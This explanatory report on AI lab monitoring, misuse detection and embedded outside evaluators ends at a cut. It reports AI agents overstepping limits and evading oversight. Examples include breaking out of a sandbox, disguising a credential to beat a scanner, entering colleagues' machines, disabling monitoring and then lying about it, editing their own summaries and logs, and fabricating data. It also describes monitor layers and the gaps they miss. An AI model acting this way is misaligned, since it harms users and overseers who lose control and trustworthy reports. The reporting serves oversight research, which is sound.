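OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring and into getting models to confess what they have done. Activation monitoring uses probes that read a model's internal activations, so it would not depend on what the model writes, but developers need examples to train the probes. OpenAI's monitor has never flagged an action as part of a broader misaligned plan, except in false alarms and OpenAI's own artificial tests. A probe for such plans would therefore have to be trained on invented cases, and it might not recognise a real one.

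## How monitoring runs in live use and what it has caught

Most of what outsiders know about monitoring in live use comes from the labs. OpenAI has described how it monitors its employees' AI agents and the models it is training. Anthropic has published cases of customers it caught misusing its models.

### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers.

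IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Assuming at least 20 million sessions, that is at most about one alert per 20,000. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own staff testing the monitor, so the rate in ordinary work was lower. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

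These numbers could mean that the agents seldom misbehaved seriously, or that the monitor missed cases. OpenAI's evidence that it didn't miss cases is that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't. But the cases employees notice are probably the easiest to detect. If an agent deceived both its user and the monitor, neither would have reported it.

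### From single actions to whole sessions

A monitor that reads a session after it ends can't stop anything that happens during it. This mattered more once OpenAI's staff began using a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that this model often kept trying when a sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

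In one test, a user told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already seen the technique and used it in their own entries.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it did this to get around the scanner.

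Many safety controls approve or block one action at a time. OpenAI concluded that this was no longer enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It paused internal use of a new model and built a monitor that follows the entire session as it happens. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user to review it, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the new model to remember them better.

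To test the safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything it missed as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to get into colleagues' machines, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. OpenAI's low rating for that case seems to be partly due to luck, because the command timed out.

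OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the next several weeks. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the newsletter writer thezvi praised the company for taking the model offline and publishing the details. But he rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that will get around restrictions whenever they can. He argued that a lab can learn from each failure and fix the underlying cause, but that only patching one failure after another leads to trouble later.

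### The four layers of October 2026

After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI extended live monitoring to training. It had left the model that escaped unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In August, it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Activation probes checked every token, and OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost. Anthropic reports about 1% for its latest misuse classifiers, although the two systems do different jobs.

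The system had four layers by 29 October, when the company published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The table is based on NDTV Profit's account.

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines | Where cases go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, along with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1 | An AI reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
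| 2 | Investigating agents | Transcripts from the whole task, and the task's purpose | Sensitive workloads go to layer 3; for others, an agent can alert staff directly |
| 3 | Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | An agent decides whether to alert staff |

The random 5% is a check on the probes. If they miss something, the reviewer still has a one in 20 chance of seeing it. That isn't much protection against a single serious incident, but it helps with failures that recur. If the probes missed the same kind of misbehaviour 14 times, the chance that the reviewer would see at least one case is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. After 59 misses it is about 95%. OpenAI can also use the sample to estimate how much the probes miss overall, since each case the reviewer finds there represents about 20. This only works for misbehaviour that the reviewer can recognise.

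The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For internal coding and the most advanced training runs, it checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. Agents write these summaries when they run out of room for the full record and then continue from them, so an agent that alters its summary can change its own instructions. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had found 27 instances of an unreleased model editing its summaries, sometimes to disregard its normal constraints.

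At layer 2, an agent reconstructs what happened and can write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate agents for security and alignment. The security agent looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as a sandbox escape. The alignment agent looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

Layer 3 compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, because a transcript can be wrong. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that about one in five of the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach had tried to tamper with their own activity records. A network log can show that a machine contacted an outside server even if the agent's record omits it, provided the agent can't edit the log too.

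### Which work the system covers

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI's monitoring system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most workloads for models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

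Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip layer 0's probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which probably means they would flag so much of this traffic that screening it first would save little. Skipping them also seems to be a change from August, when OpenAI relied on probes to monitor its training runs. It should improve recall, because the reviewer checks all of the traffic, but it takes more compute.

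In November, OpenAI said it monitored frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments where models use tools. Outside red-teamers have found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the team at OpenAI estimated that only about 75% to 94% of relevant internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the estimate describes the system on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was still expanding it.

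### Alerting people and stopping a model

High-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes of the first alert, so they can examine the affected systems and contain the problem. Some critical alerts automatically pause the work while people investigate. In a September training run, the monitoring system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI tested the system on a replay of the Hugging Face incident, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped.

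*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to the model once someone decides to stop the job. Every research job that uses an agent needs an approved safety case and an ID number from Control Room. Each time the job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether that ID still has permission. To stop the job, a monitor signals Control Room to withdraw the permission.

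The model stops producing output for that job after at most 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores earlier answers from Control Room to handle the number of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. But the system can only stop further output. It does not undo what the model has already done, and a program the model has started could presumably keep running.

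OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to hold critical protections. Putting it there may also make it harder for an agent to remove. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes an incident on 6 October in which GPT-6 Astra removed OpenAI's monitoring from a program it was moving to a new system, then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI has since been making its monitoring harder for agents to disable, and is studying whether its agents tend to evade it.

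### Monitoring without teaching a model to hide

OpenAI's earlier research showed that a model can learn to hide its intentions if training penalises it for revealing them. So when the monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data. The monitor runs separately, so training does not have to wait for investigations to finish.

The disadvantage is that the model may receive a reward for misbehaviour that the monitor has caught. OpenAI has to correct that misbehaviour by other means, such as fixing the task that encouraged it.

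### What internal monitoring has found

In September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six incidents and a framework for releasing such reports regularly. Any employee can now flag an incident for disclosure, though technical staff decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish sooner, even when it has not fully solved the problem. Its earlier disclosures had been irregular, partly because it often waited until it had several cases to report together.

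ITPro describes an incident in which a user asked a model to find earnings figures. The model searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. In another incident, agents that were supposed to use only local files shared files through a public website.

OpenAI warned readers not to use the six reports to judge how often misalignment happens. It has also had to search old records for incidents it missed at the time. By autumn, according to The Indian Express, it was reviewing 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day and had told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents.

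Arora named four kinds of behaviour that current systems are especially likely to miss:

- slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to set off an alarm
- coordination between agents, where no single agent looks suspicious
- changes that an agent makes to its own activity logs
- use of a permitted tool for a purpose that nobody intended.

OpenAI's system addresses some of these. The reviewer sees more than one action at a time, and layer 3 does not rely on the agent's own record. Coordination is harder to detect, particularly between agents at different companies, because each company sees only its own side of the exchange. Detecting the last item on the list depends on how clearly the agent's permissions are defined. If an employer has never written down what an agent may do, the monitor's output is a guess.

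### Customers and their accounts

OpenAI also uses a version of this system for some customers of its most capable models. In products that support it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and businesses can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Unlike the internal system, this version does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. This design suits cases in which an agent acts against its user's wishes, but when the user wants something harmful, the lab has to detect it in other ways.

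Labs use classifiers to check individual requests and answers, but a user can spread a harmful project over many requests that look harmless separately. Labs therefore also investigate accounts, looking at what an account has done over time and whether it is linked to others. If investigators conclude that someone is misusing the model, the lab can ban the accounts, use what it learned to improve its classifiers, and pass information to the authorities or other companies.

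Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the number and sophistication of the techniques a user tried could help it judge how dangerous the user was.

Anthropic's best-known case involved a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed with high confidence was backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. It passed its requests off as legitimate security testing and split the work into tasks that looked routine. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts, and informed the affected organisations and the authorities. In its November 2025 report, Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign.

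Anthropic used account-level detection to identify the whole operation from requests that its other safeguards had let through, but by then the group had already succeeded against a few of its targets.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biology. CyberScoop mentions a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

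The report also includes nine influence operations, in which groups created content for networks of social media accounts. Social media companies can detect such an operation once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic said it may see one while the group is still building it (Ortutay, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026).

*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes five cases involving research that could support biological weapons. The safeguards worked much better in some cases than in others.

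In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request came through a platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and, when Claude refused a prompt, sent it to other models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator regained access with new identities.

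A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this person from using Anthropic's more capable models, but not its weaker ones. Anthropic estimated that Claude gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

One user had Claude Opus 5 prepare a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, which include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The work took about an hour and covered the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifier did not block it because the application presented the research as a way to weaken a virus. The account belonged to an anonymous reseller with more than a dozen customers.

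**Toxins.** In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins, mostly for what they described as medical purposes. Anthropic banned one of them for evading its regional restrictions. The other wrote progress reports with Claude that were vague about which biological agents were involved, which Anthropic took as a sign of concealment.

Anthropic says it blocked every malicious activity it identified, but the blocks came at very different stages. The classifier stopped the chikungunya request before Claude could help. The bird flu researcher had weeks of assistance before the ban, and the orthopoxvirus application was already complete. The reseller case also shows why monitoring by account is imperfect. When a dozen people share an account, investigators have to work out which requests belong together, and banning the account doesn't identify any of the people using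 it.

It is also unclear how many of these were misuse. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Research on how a virus evades the immune system can help with vaccines as well as weapons. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian. Nobody can calculate an exact recall or false-positive rate for cases like these, because nobody outside the projects knows which were harmful.

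OpenAI has published reports on malicious use of its models since 2024, and Google has done the same for Gemini since January 2025. Anthropic argues that AI providers can see threats in real-world use that governments cannot, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. That makes the reports valuable but also difficult for anyone else to check.

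### Cases the labs did not catch

A misuse report covers only the misuse a lab caught. If the number of banned accounts doubles in a year, misuse may have doubled, the lab may have improved its detection, or it may have more customers. Labs also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic described the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse.

Internal monitoring has a similar problem. OpenAI points out that changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare one model with the next. OpenAI's internal traffic also reflects how its researchers work, so a model that behaves well there may behave differently for a hospital or a bank. A lab can get some idea of what it misses by planting test cases in live traffic or reviewing a random sample, as OpenAI does with its 5% sample. Both methods give better evidence than a count of alerts, though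 planted cases test only the kinds of misbehaviour someone thought of.

### How fast "real time" is

Labs use the phrase "real-time monitoring" for checks that happen at very different speeds.

| Check | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Classifier on a customer's answer | While the model is writing |
| Control Room | Up to 35 seconds after a decision to stop a job |
| Alert to OpenAI's staff | Typically within 15 minutes of the first alert |
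| OpenAI's reviewer, for internal coding and frontier training | At the end of a turn, or when the agent summarises its work |
| OpenAI's coding monitor of March 2026 | After the session |
| Anthropic's ban on the bird flu researcher | After several weeks of use |

Because a turn can last a long time when an agent works alone, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for internal coding and frontier training. Even then, if an agent did something just after one check, up to 45 minutes could pass before an alert reached anyone, with 30 minutes until the next check and up to 15 more for the alert. This is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes hours or days, but too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database or uploading a small file, so a lab still needs a sandbox or a permission check that blocks such actions.

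### Privacy

Monitoring requires people or software to read what customers write, but many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data. OpenAI offers them a policy called zero data retention, under which software can still check each session for abuse but the company does not keep the contents. According to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026), the checks work one session at a time, so someone who develops malware over several conversations may avoid detection.

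In August 2026, OpenAI began previewing a possible solution called Private Safety Processing with selected customers. An AI agent looks for patterns across a customer's conversations and sends OpenAI a signal if it finds likely abuse, without giving OpenAI access to the underlying data. OpenAI can then ask the customer for more information, and the customer may choose to share the data. An honest company with one rogue employee would probably cooperate, but a customer that is itself responsible for the abuse has good reason to refuse. OpenAI would then have to act on the signal alone.

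Since June 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed it to keep conversations with its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days, though it offers zero data retention for its other models. Only a small group of approved people can read the conversations, and they cannot alter or suppress the log that records each review. Keeping the conversations gives investigators evidence, but it has worried some businesses that handle a lot of sensitive information.

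### Models outside the lab's view

No retention policy helps with an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computers, and none of the misuse reports covers such use. A ban may also send a determined user to another model. The platform in the chikungunya case automatically switched to another model whenever Claude refused a request. Sharing information with other companies helps only if they run monitored services too.

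### When safeguards block defenders

The same safeguards can hinder people who have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. Someone investigating a cyberattack has to show the model malicious code and intrusion logs, which a classifier can easily mistake for an attack. Google DeepMind's probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as harmless coding requests.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the breach, so it had to use an open-weight model. It could do this because a suitable model was available and its staff knew how to run it. A smaller organisation might lose time during an attack.

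Labs also face this choice in biology. Anthropic said it had been certain that its 2025 models were too weak to help a skilled user with dangerous research, but could no longer be certain of this for its current models. It therefore restricted a wide range of biology questions, including many with legitimate uses, in newer models such as Claude Fable 5. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that companies had to make value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight.

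As a remedy, Anthropic proposes combining strong filters with programmes for trusted users, in which it would verify researchers' identities and the legitimacy of their work. A lab could then keep strict filters for unverified users while giving virologists and security teams more freedom. But such a programme would have to detect false identities, and the operator in the chikungunya case has already used new ones to regain access.

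## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Testing a finished model reveals little about how the lab trained it or how its staff use it. To find out, an outsider has to read internal documents, interview staff and test models that the public can't use. An embedded evaluator does this from within the lab, with access close to an employee's.

This kind of access is new. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early post on the Alignment Forum, quotes METR as saying that it had tried out informal procedures with Anthropic and OpenAI but did not yet have formal arrangements. Since then, METR has gone from reviewing one company's documents to working in that company's offices.

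### Reviewing a company's own risk report

In summer 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting by itself contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report argued that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It covered nine ways such sabotage could happen, such as the model planting backdoors in code or copying itself out of the company. The argument relied on three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

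METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked the report's argument. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests. METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions METR expected its conclusion to depend on.

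METR followed up in writing and in interviews with key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and how far training might have put pressure on the chain of thought. It also asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that Anthropic had seen in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. METR considered this unlikely and did not think it created a significant risk.

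METR also reviewed the redactions, which were fairly small and each marked in the text, and agreed that they covered commercially sensitive details or information that someone could misuse. Some of the redacted material, about differences between Claude models, mattered to METR's conclusion, so Anthropic added a general description of it at METR's request.

This kind of review can expose a weak argument, but the reviewer depends on the company to answer truthfully and provide the relevant documents. If Anthropic had left out an awkward internal study, METR might not have known to ask for it.

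METR (2026) did a similar review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR (2026) was more critical two months later, when it reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. It publicly judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even though METR depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

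### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, published in May. The companies saw a draft a week beforehand but had no right to approve it.

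METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

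This assessment did not depend on a product launch, so it could cover models that only the labs' own staff were using. METR can also repeat it on a schedule to see whether a company's safeguards keep up with its models.

METR disclosed the compromises it made to get the companies to take part. A company could leave at any point before approving disclosures, and METR would not tell anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public, and METR mentioned these changes only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions.

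METR also wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report does little to show which of the four had the weakest safeguards. METR still stood by its conclusions.

The report also drew on exercises in which outsiders attacked a company's safeguards from within. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's monitoring. Outsiders found the vulnerabilities in both companies' monitoring through these exercises. The exercises took very little staff time and, unlike a review of documents, did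 not depend on the company's own description of how well its monitoring worked.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside the leading labs and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The terms took longer to settle. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. On 14 October, METR published the terms it wanted from developers, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

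Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

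Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

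SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Starting with a small project makes sense when sensitive information is involved, but an evaluator hoping for more access and freedom also has a reason not to upset the company that decides whether to grant them.

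### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

The most detailed inspection so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speedup was due to AI itself. If AI helps a lab build better AI, the risks may grow faster than the safeguards, and most of the data that would show this is inside the labs.

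METR did its study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models under an earlier agreement, separate from the one for its six embedded staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, staff numbers and use of AI.

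METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies heavily on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

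speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The estimated speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year's work produces as much progress as about 23 months did before. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times. METR suggested that either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier scores or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

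METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled, AI contributed 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without that contribution Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

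The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, so METR's earlier objections to staff surveys also apply to it. Even if employees do finish their own tasks 12 times as fast, the company may speed up much less, because some work has to wait for experiments or other people.

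According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months. But METR's view changed during the assessment, and it acknowledged that it might have missed something. It also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions that METR's team disagreed on some points.

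METR published a second document on the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

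METR had both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, so it could make a comparison that ordinary readers could not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the versions differed. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

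The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean the company was well short of doubling its speed. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is good evidence for the value of inspection, since nobody could have shown the understatement by testing Anthropic's released models.

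### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR complained that the redactions made the public rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

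Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

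McCandlish's safety argument is plausible. If Anthropic has found a good way to use AI in research, a full account of it would help every competitor. But outsiders need much the same information to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and outsiders can't tell which passages it removed for safety and which it removed to protect its business.

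METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Other experts might have found the evidence more or less concerning than METR did. A company could let a few more experts read the full report under a duty of confidentiality, which would provide a second opinion without making the redacted details public.

These redactions were far more extensive than Anthropic's in 2025, which drew no complaints. METR's newer agreement allows only narrowly defined redactions, which should help. But according to Reuters, a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and labs said the companies' most valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Even a narrowly defined redaction can therefore remove the most important evidence.

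### Who pays and who chooses

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens. For the assessment of Anthropic's research, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data.

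A lab cannot cut METR's salaries, but it can refuse METR access next time, and METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that this possibility affected METR's choices. The terms vary by project. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

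A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the lab it assesses. Accenture doesn't meet that standard. A firm with a large partnership at stake may soften a finding that would embarrass its partner, perhaps without anyone asking it to. Financial auditors also take money from the companies they audit, but many countries' laws limit what else they can sell to those companies. Direct payment does have an advantage, since a large firm can hire more people than most charities can.

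The labs also decide who inspects them. Even if every evaluator is honest, a lab can pick one whose methods or interests make it unlikely to ask the most damaging questions. Someone else could choose the evaluator. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. Inspectors who answered to such a body would be less dependent on management, but still not independent of the company.

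### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Inspectors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, which Balesni had also worked on. Both were also lead authors on the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring.

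Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

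Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He called the dismissals "pretextual". Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that raising concerns or working closely with outside groups could get them fired.

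OpenAI denied all this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their open letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It also agreed with the letter that labs need to preserve their ability to monitor models.

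OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and it declined to discuss individual cases, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if the researchers did break the rules, the dismissals may affect future inspections, because their colleagues still don't know exactly what they did wrong, and employees who are unsure what they can share have good reason to tell an evaluator very little. Written rules about what staff may discuss would help, as would the private interviews that METR has asked for.

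### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

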